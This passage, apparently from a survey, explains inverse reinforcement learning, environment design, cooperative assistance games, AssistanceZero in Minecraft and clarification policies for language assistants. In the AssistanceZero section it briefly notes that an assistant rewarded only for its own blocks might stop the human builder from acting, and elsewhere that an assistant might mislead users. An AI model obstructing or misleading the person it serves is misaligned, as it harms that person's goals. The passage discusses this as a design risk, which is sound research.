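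Under these assumptions, the possible reward functions fall into finitely many groups, because there are finitely many deterministic policies. The reward functions in each group share the same optimal responses to a given commitment. Whenever a wrong guess reduces the pair's reward, there is a positive chance that the teacher's response rules out the guess's whole group. Only finitely many groups can be ruled out, and after that every remaining reward function leads to an optimal policy.

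The assumption that mistakes become visible can fail in simple cases. Suppose the robot can open only one of two doors at a time, and the teacher prefers what is behind door B to what is behind door A. If the robot guesses that she prefers A, it opens door A, and she goes through because A is better than nothing. A teacher who preferred A would do the same. The robot's guess changes from episode to episode with its random weights, and the robot never finds out which she prefers.

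The robot could find out by opening one door at random at each step, so that the teacher has to choose which one to try. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delays would reduce the reward in that episode by about 9%. But the algorithm never gives up reward in exchange for information, because it always follows the policy that looks best under its current guess.

### When the teacher makes mistakes

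For a fallible teacher, Kleine Büning and colleagues replace the inequalities with Bayes' rule. They assume the teacher is Boltzmann-rational, with a rationality parameter β that the robot does not know. The robot updates its beliefs about r and β together, using the Q-values of the environment that its policy created in each episode. It cannot calculate the posterior exactly, so it takes samples using a random walk that spends more time on more likely values of r and β. It then averages the samples and plans its next commitment as if the averages were correct. This version can learn from single episodes, without seeing the teacher's full policy.

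Planning is harder with a fallible teacher because there may be no single commitment that is best from every state. Suppose she stands at a fork, with β = 1 and no discounting. The left path leads to coffee, worth 3. The right path leads to a side room where she gets either a biscuit, worth 1, or nothing, depending on the robot's policy.

If the robot commits to giving her the biscuit, she turns right by mistake with probability exp(1)/(exp(3) + exp(1)), or 0.12, and the average reward is 2.76. If it commits to giving her nothing, turning right is a worse mistake, so she makes it less often, with probability 0.05, and the average reward rises to 2.86. Withholding the biscuit is therefore the better commitment from the fork, although giving it to her is better from the side room.

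An optimal teacher never turns right, so the conflict disappears. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the conflict can arise with any teacher whose probability of choosing an action is proportional to a strictly increasing function of the action's value. It can also arise with a teacher who usually acts optimally but occasionally picks an action at random.

The conflict matters because the standard way to solve an MDP, finding the best action state by state, requires a single policy that is best from every state. The researchers' planning algorithm assumes such a policy exists, so it may commit the robot to a suboptimal one. The algorithm keeps two sets of values, one for the reward the pair will actually get given the teacher's mistakes, and one for how valuable she believes each action is. In simulations, it did better than the robot's half of the optimal joint policy. The advantage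 was largest for the least reliable teachers and almost vanished at β = 20.

### The Maze-Maker experiments

The researchers tested both learning methods in a game called Maze-Maker. The robot and the teacher jointly move a cart around a 7 × 7 grid, collecting three rewards worth 1, 2 and 3 that disappear once collected. All the doors between cells are locked, but at each step the robot can unlock two of the four around the cart. The teacher chooses a direction, and her move succeeds with probability 0.8. Otherwise the cart moves to a random neighbouring cell. With 49 cells and 8 combinations of remaining rewards, the game has 392 states. The researchers also tested the methods on random problems with 200 states and four actions per player.

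In the first experiment, the teacher was optimal and the robot observed her full policy. Kleine Büning and colleagues compared the interactive robot with Ng and Russell's maximum-margin IRL, which used only the teacher's response to the robot's first, randomly chosen policy. The interactive robot had much lower regret after a few episodes in both kinds of problem. In the second experiment, the teacher was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, which was not given to the robot, and the robot observed one episode at a time. The comparison method received the same number of episodes, all with the same initial robot policy. It improved with more episodes, but the interactive robot again did much better. The results cover 30 episodes, averaged over 5 runs in the first experiment and 10 in the second.

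The results show that the robot learns more from observing a teacher in several environments than from observing her repeatedly in one. The experiments did not compare the robot with one that varied its policy at random, so they do not show that it chose its environments well. The teachers were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed. They knew in advance which doors the robot would unlock in all 392 states, which is more than a person could take in. The researchers suggest extending the work to a teacher who learns about the robot's policy only by watching its actions.

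### Choosing environments deliberately

Two of the same researchers later supplied the missing comparison. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a robot that chooses the teacher's environment and then only watches. It picks the environment T that maximises

min over policies π of the average over r of [value of the best policy for r in T − value of π in T]

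The average is over the robot's current beliefs about r, and both values are measured under r. The robot looks for an environment in which even its best policy would probably do badly because the robot does not know what the teacher wants. This avoids wasting demonstrations on rewards that make no difference to behaviour. It also avoids mazes that nobody can solve, since every policy does equally badly in them.

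In one test, a simulated teacher walked to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. The robot moved the obstacles and watched two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the teacher visited only the nearest goal, so the robot didn't find the others. The robot also failed to find all the goals when the obstacles were placed randomly, and some of those mazes had no solution.

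The researchers then tried four tasks with continuous movement: one in a maze and three with simulated bodies called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Each robot saw 50 demonstrations, and the researchers then tested its learned reward function in ten new environments. In the table, a score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means the teacher's performance.

| Task | Environments chosen by the robot | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
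|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Choosing environments deliberately helped in the maze and with Swimmer. With the other two bodies, random choice did about as well, given standard errors of up to 13 points, and most of the benefit seems to have come from the variety of environments alone. Learning a reward function was not always the best approach. With Swimmer, a robot that copied the teacher's actions scored 130, because the same movements worked well in all the test environments.

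That method came without guarantees about how many demonstrations it needs. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) provide such guarantees for a robot that chooses from a fixed list of environments. They measure how much the robot can learn from an environment by how strongly the teacher's behaviour there would change if her reward function changed slightly.

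Their robot first goes through the list in turn until its estimate is reliable. It then always picks the environment that offers the most information compared with what it has already gathered. The researchers prove that this environment also has the largest upper bound on the robot's error, so the teacher gives demonstrations where the robot's estimate may be furthest off.

The loss in the worst environment on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate does not depend on how many environments are on the list, although the bound on the duration of the first phase does. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally good reward function. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the robot knows how noisy the teacher is. If the robot is wrong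 about the noise, the bound on the loss grows with the teacher's suboptimality.

Some related methods change less of the teacher's situation, or let someone other than the robot choose the change. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the robot chooses only the teacher's starting state. This can show how she behaves in states she would otherwise avoid. But the transitions stay the same, so this method cannot remove the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues found even when the robot knows the teacher's policy in every state.

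In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) let a teacher who knows the reward function choose the environments. They show that comparisons, corrections and stops also leave some ambiguity in a single environment, however many the teacher gives. Their algorithm looks for environments whose inequalities complement each other, then picks feedback within them that takes little effort to give. In simulations, this led to lower regret in new environments than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly.

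### Paying for information

Choosing an environment for what it will reveal can conflict with helping the teacher, as in the example with the two doors. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, build this trade-off into the leader's decision. Their leader has its own costs and does not know the follower's. In each round it picks the action that minimises

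expected cost − ρ × expected information about the follower

The weight ρ shrinks towards zero over time, so the leader explores early and later concentrates on its own costs. The researchers prove that the leader's estimate converges to the follower's true cost function, and in simulations the leader reached the best commitment faster than one that did not explore. However, they assume that any two candidate cost functions lead to different behaviour whatever the leader does. The example with the two doors violates this assumption, so the proof does not cover cases like it, in which the leader cannot learn without exploring.

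Sometimes the teacher's situation varies as a by-product of the learner pursuing its own goal. In Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues' *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), a leader repeatedly adjusts its policy for its own ends, and each adjustment gives the follower a new environment. The researchers prove that combining the evidence from all these environments identifies the follower's reward up to a constant, provided that the follower is optimal, its reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the environments together leave no combination of weights undetermined. In a simulated building, where the leader set the insulation and airflow and the follower ran the heating, a leader that estimated the reward only once did clearly worse. That version also lacked a numerical safeguard against unstable estimates, so the difference was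 not due to the variety alone.

All these experiments used simulated teachers or followers, but *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on 25 people. To create an environment for a comparison question, the robot samples reward functions from its current beliefs, plans the best trajectory for each, and searches for the environment where comparing two of these trajectories would be most informative. In one task a robot arm carried coffee across a cluttered table, and in the other a delivery robot chose a route through streets. Each participant answered six questions per task for each method.

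The researchers measured the correlation between the learned rewards and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the table task, the median was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 for a method that kept to one environment. In the delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. The differences between CRED and the other methods were all statistically significant, except the difference from random trajectories in the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer.

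As in several earlier studies, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. Participants compared trajectories drawn as arrows in new environments that existed only in simulation. They did not have to act in those environments, so the study does not test whether people respond to a rearranged room as Kleine Büning and colleagues' model assumes.

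## The game in which only the human knows the shared reward

The leader in Chen and colleagues' game needed a weight, ρ, to balance gaining information against its own costs. An assistance game doesn't need one, because the value of information is the extra reward it later brings the teacher. A robot that plans far enough ahead can therefore work out when to learn and when to help.

### The elements of the game

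Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their version of the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has the following elements:

- S, the set of states of the world, which both players can see
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions available to the teacher and the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the chance of each next state given both players' actions
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters; one θ is true throughout the game, and only the teacher sees it
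- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a single reward function that pays both players the same amount
- P₀(s, θ), a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- γ, the discount factor

At each step, both players see the state, act at the same time and then see each other's actions. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions, but not on the rewards, because they would reveal θ.

The reward depends on the state of the world, so it can be 1 when the teacher has coffee, no matter who fetched it, and 0 when the robot merely holds a cup of its own. This gives the robot no incentive to get coffee for itself.

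The shared reward also gives the robot a reason to learn. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 to the teacher and the wrong one −1, and the robot believes with probability 0.7 that she wants coffee. Bringing coffee now has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If her next step will show which drink she wants, the robot can wait and then bring the right one, which is worth 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. The teacher has a reason to teach, because she gets more reward when the robot knows what she wants.

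The hidden-goal MDP, an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, treated the human as part of the robot's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player so that the model would include her incentive to teach. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a formalisation of one class of "assistance games".

### From two players to one planner

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see the whole state and has to plan with a belief about it. Games in which several players each have private information are much harder. The time that general algorithms need for them grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to an ordinary POMDP with a single decision-maker. The proof imagines a coordinator who sees everything that both players see,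 but not θ. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The coordinator gives the robot an action, and gives the teacher a decision rule that lists one action for every possible θ.
2. The teacher looks up her own θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
3. The coordinator sees her action, rules out every θ for which the rule lists a different one, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

The coordinator is uncertain only about θ, so the POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states. In a general two-player game, the hidden state would also have to include all of each player's private observations so far.

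The coordinator and the robot have seen the same things, so they hold the same belief about θ. The best expected reward from then on depends only on the current state and this belief, not on the rest of the history. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief, and the teacher uses only these and θ.

The difficulty is the number of decision rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a kitchen example, simplified here. The teacher wants either a sandwich, which takes two slices of bread, or a soup, which takes two tomatoes. She adds bread, adds a tomato or waits, and then the robot chooses from the same three options. The robot can learn exactly what she wants from her action if her rule is "bread for a sandwich,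 a tomato for soup", but it learns nothing if her rule is "bread in either case".

There are 3² = 9 such rules for two recipes and 3⁶ = 729 for six. In general there are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|, and the coordinator has to consider each rule paired with each of the robot's actions.

The coordinator is also a fiction because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy. When several pairs of policies are equally good, a teacher and a robot may misunderstand each other if they follow policies from different pairs.

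### Why an expert demonstration is not the best lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a two-phase version of the game to examine ordinary IRL. The teacher gives a demonstration in the learning phase, and the robot acts alone in the deployment phase. If the teacher does the task as well as she can, the robot's best response is to infer θ by IRL and then act as though θ equaled its average under the robot's belief. But if the robot responds this way, the teacher can do better by giving a demonstration that differs from the expert one.

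In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the teacher and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she earns only 1, but the robot concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own move and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

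Making one of each brings her 51 in total, while making staples brings 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore better than staples when θ is above 41/92 and, by symmetry, better than paperclips when θ is below 51/92. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

The researchers then tested this in a simulated grid, where rewards were weighted sums of either 3 or 10 features. For each number of features they drew 500 random sets of weights. A simulated teacher steered the robot for the first half of the time. The robot inferred the weights by a standard form of IRL and then acted alone from a random starting position. For every set of weights, the researchers compared an expert demonstration with an instructive one, which maximised

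reward of the path − η × (distance between the path's features and the features the robot would expect under the true θ)²

In one example, the expert went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive path visited both rewarding areas.

The instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and to more accurate estimates on two other measures. The paper plots these gaps but gives numbers only for the test statistics, with F above 962 on all three measures. With 1,000 pairs of demonstrations, an F that large means the average gap was at least roughly one standard deviation of the paired differences.

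A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the robot expected the teacher to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfection leaves the teacher few ways to communicate θ, because many values of θ lead to the same perfect path.

The teacher in these experiments was an algorithm that chose its path using the robot's rule for interpreting paths. The results show that teaching can help, but the experiments did not test whether people would find the instructive path.

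### Planning without the list of decision rules

Malik and colleagues found a way to plan without listing the teacher's decision rules. Exact POMDP algorithms work backwards from the last step. They build conditional plans for the robot, such as "add whatever she adds", and record what each plan is worth in every state under every θ. When the algorithm reaches one of the teacher's choices, it therefore already knows how the robot would respond to each of her actions. Because she knows θ, the algorithm can calculate her Q-values directly:

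Q(s, θ, aᴴ) = sum of T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × (value of the rest of the plan from s′ under θ) over all s′

The usual Bellman update, the step that passes values back from later states to earlier ones, then becomes

value of the plan in s under θ = R(s; θ) + γ × (largest Q(s, θ, aᴴ) over her actions)

In the small kitchen, suppose the robot plans to add whatever the human adds, and the right meal is worth 1. If she wants a sandwich, adding bread has a Q-value of 1, and adding a tomato or waiting has a Q-value of 0, so she adds bread. The algorithm needs three Q-values for each recipe. With two recipes, that means 6 Q-values instead of 9 rules, and with six recipes, 18 instead of 729. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that the algorithm reduces the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

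In a kitchen with two ingredients and two recipes, the standard update took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 seconds and 0.11 seconds. With four, the standard update ran out of memory, while the new one handled six recipes in 0.31 seconds. When a third ingredient was added, the standard update did not finish within two hours, and the new one took five seconds. The same idea improved approximate planning methods, which can handle larger kitchens.

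The new update also lets the robot plan for a teacher who makes mistakes. The algorithm replaces her largest Q-value with the average of her Q-values, weighted by how likely she is to choose each action. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and wants a sandwich, she adds bread with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + 2), or 0.79, so the plan is worth 0.79 instead of 1. The update works with any other model of her mistakes in which her choices depend only on her Q-values. But those Q-values take the robot's plan into account, so even a teacher who makes mistakes has to know how the robot will respond.

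This second requirement mattered more in Malik and colleagues' simulations, which used three ingredients and four recipes. When the teacher chose her actions with the robot's response in mind, the pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time, even if she made Boltzmann-rational mistakes. When she chose as though she were alone, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no mistakes and about 40% if she did.

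### Learning first, or learning while helping

Many systems that learn rewards first estimate the reward function from demonstrations or answers, then optimise the estimate. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues argued that a robot can serve people better if it learns and acts in a single process.

The best policy in an assistance game is at least as good as the best two-stage policy, provided that the robots in both settings have the same actions and the same correct model of the teacher. This part of the argument follows from the definitions. A robot in an assistance game can always ask questions first and then act on the answers, so every two-stage policy is also available to it.

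A robot that learns the reward while helping often does strictly better than a two-stage robot, which learns the reward first and then acts. Suppose the teacher is on the phone for five minutes, and the robot does not know whether she wants coffee or tea. Both need hot water, which takes four minutes to boil. A two-stage robot waits for her answer before it does anything, so the water is ready after nine minutes. A robot that learns while helping boils the water during the call. It can also skip questions whose answers would make no difference, such as which drink she wants when there is no tea in the flat.

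*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) tested a related idea with an assistant that recommends decisions to a simulated person and learns her reward function and biases from how she responds. The assistant did significantly better than methods that first elicited the reward function and then took over the decisions. However, it also left her in charge of the decisions, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of learning while helping.

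The advantage also depends on the robot's model of the teacher. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who does not yet know her own reward function and discovers it by trying the options. In simulations, a robot that knew how she was learning reduced regret for most of the learners tested, but one that assumed she already knew what she wanted, apart from some noise, could leave her worse off than having no robot. The argument from the definitions assumes a correct model, so it does not cover such cases.

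### Building houses in Minecraft

Computing the best policy is another obstacle. In *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, one of the researchers behind the bandit paper writes that assistance games never gained much traction, and suggests that they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. The default became a cruder, two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model of people's preferences and then optimises an AI system against it.

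Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) set out to show in *AssistanceZero* that larger games can be solved. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

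The researchers simplified the game by fixing the builder's policy in advance. This makes her part of the assistant's surroundings, as in Fern and colleagues' model, and leaves a POMDP with one decision-maker. They first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common "model-free" algorithm, which adjusts a policy towards higher rewards without learning to predict what will happen. The resulting assistant did almost nothing. The researchers think that, early in training, it mostly learned that placing and breaking blocks tends to be a mistake when the goal is unknown.

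Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But the researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the builder from acting so it can place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the blueprint and the builder's next action. To choose an action, the program simulates many possible futures. Each simulation has four steps:

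1. It picks an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations, that the network recommends, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws the builder's action from the network's predictions.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward from the predicted blueprint.
4. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, uses the network's estimate of that situation's value, and updates the estimates for the actions that led there.

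For each of the 1,100 locations, the network gives a probability for each kind of block. The program can estimate the reward from these probabilities without listing the possible houses, because the reward counts each block separately. If an empty location should hold stone with probability 0.8 and stay empty with probability 0.2, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The assistant also needed a realistic builder to train with. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them with a human assistant, and compared eight models of how people build. Models that maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built far too fast. Two of them completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The most useful models combined imitation with search,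 and one of these completed 26% of a house in three minutes.

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict the builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other started from this model and also learned to copy the human assistant in the recordings. The table shows the results with simulated builders on houses the assistants had not seen in training.

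| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's block changes | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| Imitation and search | None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Predicts the builder | 90% | 240 | 2% |
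| Imitation and search | Copies a human assistant | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it acted without searching, so its advantage over PPO came from better training rather than from extra computation when choosing actions. The comparison with the copying assistant is less even, because that assistant had only nine sessions of a human assistant to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise with a simulated builder throughout its training. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this task, so the experiment does not directly test Shah and colleagues' argument about learning rewards first.

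Finally, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in an order that varied between participants. They were not told which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They changed significantly fewer blocks themselves with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

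The assistant learned to interpret people by training with a partner that did not learn to teach. In the formal model, the builder's actions depend only on the state and the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper to justify this, but the optimal policies in that paper also depend on the robot's belief. A teacher who ignores that belief cannot tell whether the assistant has already understood her.

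### Assistants that ask questions in words

Laidlaw and colleagues also proposed applying assistance games to large language models. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a written description of what the user wants. One language model would play the user, and another, which can see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that misled the user would gain little, because the judge would still give it a low score.

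Later work has adopted much of this design. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) gives a simulated user an ambiguous question and its intended meaning. The user passes only the question to the assistant, which learns when to ask for clarification. The user is instructed to answer without revealing the full meaning. A cooperative teacher would have no reason to withhold it, so this setup keeps the assistant's role in the game but drops the human's role as teacher.

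*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) takes users' goals from records of real conversations and trains assistants on simulated exchanges of up to five rounds, with a judge that is given the goal. As the paper points out, the simulated user supplies the transition probabilities, so the assistant has trained in the wrong environment if real users respond differently.

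*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses the game while the assistant is running instead of during training. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then estimates whether asking a question would bring the user more reward than acting at once, after subtracting a penalty for the messages.

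Suppose the teacher asks for "something hot", and the robot assigns probability 0.6 to coffee and 0.4 to tea. The right drink gives a reward of 1, the wrong one gives 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the robot has only one attempt, making coffee has an expected reward of 0.6, while asking first gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it should ask. If the teacher can correct it afterwards, making coffee has an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.96, so it should make the coffee. If a wasted drink also subtracts 0.3, the expected reward of making coffee falls to 0.84, and the robot should ask.

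Expected information gain, the measure Bıyık and colleagues used, cannot make these distinctions. It gives a high score to a question about her favourite mug if the answer is uncertain, even when every mug in the flat is in the dishwasher.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a simulated household assistant that cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Given examples of users, it satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct its answers. Language models that simply reasoned for longer before responding tended to ask fewer questions, even when asking would have helped.

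REVOIR looks only one question or correction ahead, and it was tested only with simulated users. In the household test, it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, so it could not boil the water while waiting for an answer. Its results support choosing questions by their effect on the task, but not mixing questions with physical help.

In all these language systems, the simulated user follows a fixed policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) returns to a game with two active players and gives regret bounds for a human and an assistant who both learn over repeated rounds.

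*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the two players should share a reward. It considers a person learning to fly a racing drone. An assistant that shared her wish for a fast lap would take over the controls whenever she was about to make a mistake, and she might never learn to fly. The paper's coach is instead rewarded based on how well she would fly without help, so it sometimes lets her fail. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. An assistance game could represent this aim if θ included her wish to improve, but the designer would have to know that she might have that wish.

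## Teachers who teach on purpose and robots that expect it

In the paperclip example, the best teacher made one of each item instead of two staples because of what the robot would conclude. A pedagogic teacher like this chooses actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A literal robot interprets each action as if she were simply doing the task, while a pragmatic robot assumes that she chose the action to inform it. We assume for now that she correctly anticipates how the robot will interpret her.

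### How people show a task to someone else

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people really demonstrate a task differently when they want somebody to learn from it. Their model of a teacher starts with an observer who thinks she is only doing the task. This observer assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational and uses Bayes' rule to work out P(θ | path), the probability of each reward function given the path she took. The teacher then chooses her path by

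P(path | showing θ) ∝ P(θ | path)^α

The exponent α measures how strongly she prefers paths that make the observer confident in the true θ. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows without limit she always picks the clearest path.

Suppose the teacher is in a room three tiles wide and two tiles deep. She starts at the bottom middle, with coffee in the top left corner and tea in the top right, and she can step left, right or up. She wants coffee, which she can reach in two steps by going left and then up, or up and then left. Somebody who wanted tea might also start by going up, but a step left would take them away from the tea.

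Suppose the observer expects the teacher to take a wrong step 10% of the time and otherwise to choose evenly between the good steps. If she wants coffee, each route has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. If she wants tea, the probability is 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 for going up and then left, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for going left and then up. With equal priors, the observer's belief that she wants coffee rises to 0.90 if she goes up first and 0.98 if she goes left first. A teacher with α = 1 would hardly favour going left first, but one with α = 20 would choose it about five times as often as going up first.

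Ho and colleagues asked 60 people online to move through a similar grid with three possible goals. One group was told it would earn a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Reaching a goal already reveals which one it is, so the second group did not strictly need to choose a clear route. They still took the clearer route to two of the goals more often, averaging 1.82 out of 3 attempts per goal, compared with 1.05 for the first group. They also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

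A second experiment, also with 60 people, used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe, worth 0 points, or dangerous, worth −2, so there were eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe. Everyone knew which colours were safe, and everyone earned points for reaching a goal. People in the teaching group also earned the points won by another person, who watched them and then played on a different grid.

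People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that people were just doing the task, learned the reward function more accurately from the teaching group's paths, so a literal robot can benefit from teaching even though its algorithm doesn't account for it.

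The two groups won about the same number of points, because a detour over safe tiles did not lower the score. The experiment shows that people will teach when doing so does not reduce their reward, but not how much reward they would give up to teach. The participants also believed they were teaching a person, and might behave differently with a robot.

### Choosing the next demonstration

Ho and colleagues' participants could not see what their partner had learned. A teacher who can check the learner's progress can choose each demonstration to correct the learner's remaining mistakes. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) describes programs that teach a simulated learner this way, with tutoring systems for human drivers and surgeons as possible uses.

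When the reward is a weighted sum of features, their learner updates its weights after each demonstration by

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the demonstration − features expected under the learner's own policy)

If the learner would often drive over grass and the demonstration avoids it, the learner lowers its weight on grass. One of the teachers has access to this update rule and the learner's current weights, and picks the demonstration that will bring those weights closest to a target that produces good driving.

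They prove that this teacher needs a number of demonstrations proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted gap in expected reward between learner and teacher. This number grows slowly as ε shrinks. If each demonstration halved the distance to the target, for example, ten demonstrations would shrink it about a thousandfold. The proof assumes that the teacher always has a demonstration that pushes the weights in nearly the right direction, and that the learner can represent a good enough reward function.

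A more realistic teacher, tested in a driving simulator, knows neither the learner's weights nor its update rule. After every five demonstrations, the teacher asks the learner to drive five times from each starting point. It then demonstrates how to drive in the situation where the learner's expected reward differs most from the teacher's. This teacher did almost as well as the fully informed one, and both taught much faster than one that picked demonstrations at random. When the learner could already avoid cars and stones, the teacher concentrated on grass, pedestrians and a carpool lane.

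The same strategy failed when the learner could not represent the reward. The researchers changed the task so that driving in the reserved lane earned 1 point, but lost 5 if police were present. A weighted sum of separate features for "reserved lane" and "police" cannot express this. The learner made no progress in that situation, so the gap there remained the largest and the teacher kept demonstrating the same situation. Overall, the learner did worse than one that saw random demonstrations.

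Five drives from every starting point is also a lot of testing. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2024) lets the teacher see only one drive per round. The teacher chooses where that drive starts and uses IRL to infer the learner's current reward function from it. It then picks a demonstration that is unlikely under the learner's policy but likely under the correct one.

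On average, the learner's loss fell to 0.5 after 46 rounds, compared with 96 for random demonstrations and 27 for a teacher that knew the learner's policy exactly. A teacher that chose the starting points at random needed 49 rounds, so most of the benefit at this threshold came from tracking the learner rather than from choosing where to test it. A teacher that tracked the learner with standard IRL needed 102 rounds, more than random demonstrations did, because standard IRL treats old and new drives as evidence of the same reward function and the learner had changed in the meantime.

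### A robot that expects to be taught

All these learners were literal, in that they took the same lesson from a demonstration whether or not somebody had chosen it for them. People usually take that choice into account. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out that communicating through a demonstration depends on both sides understanding that it is meant to convey something, which gives a pause, a repetition or an exaggerated movement special significance.

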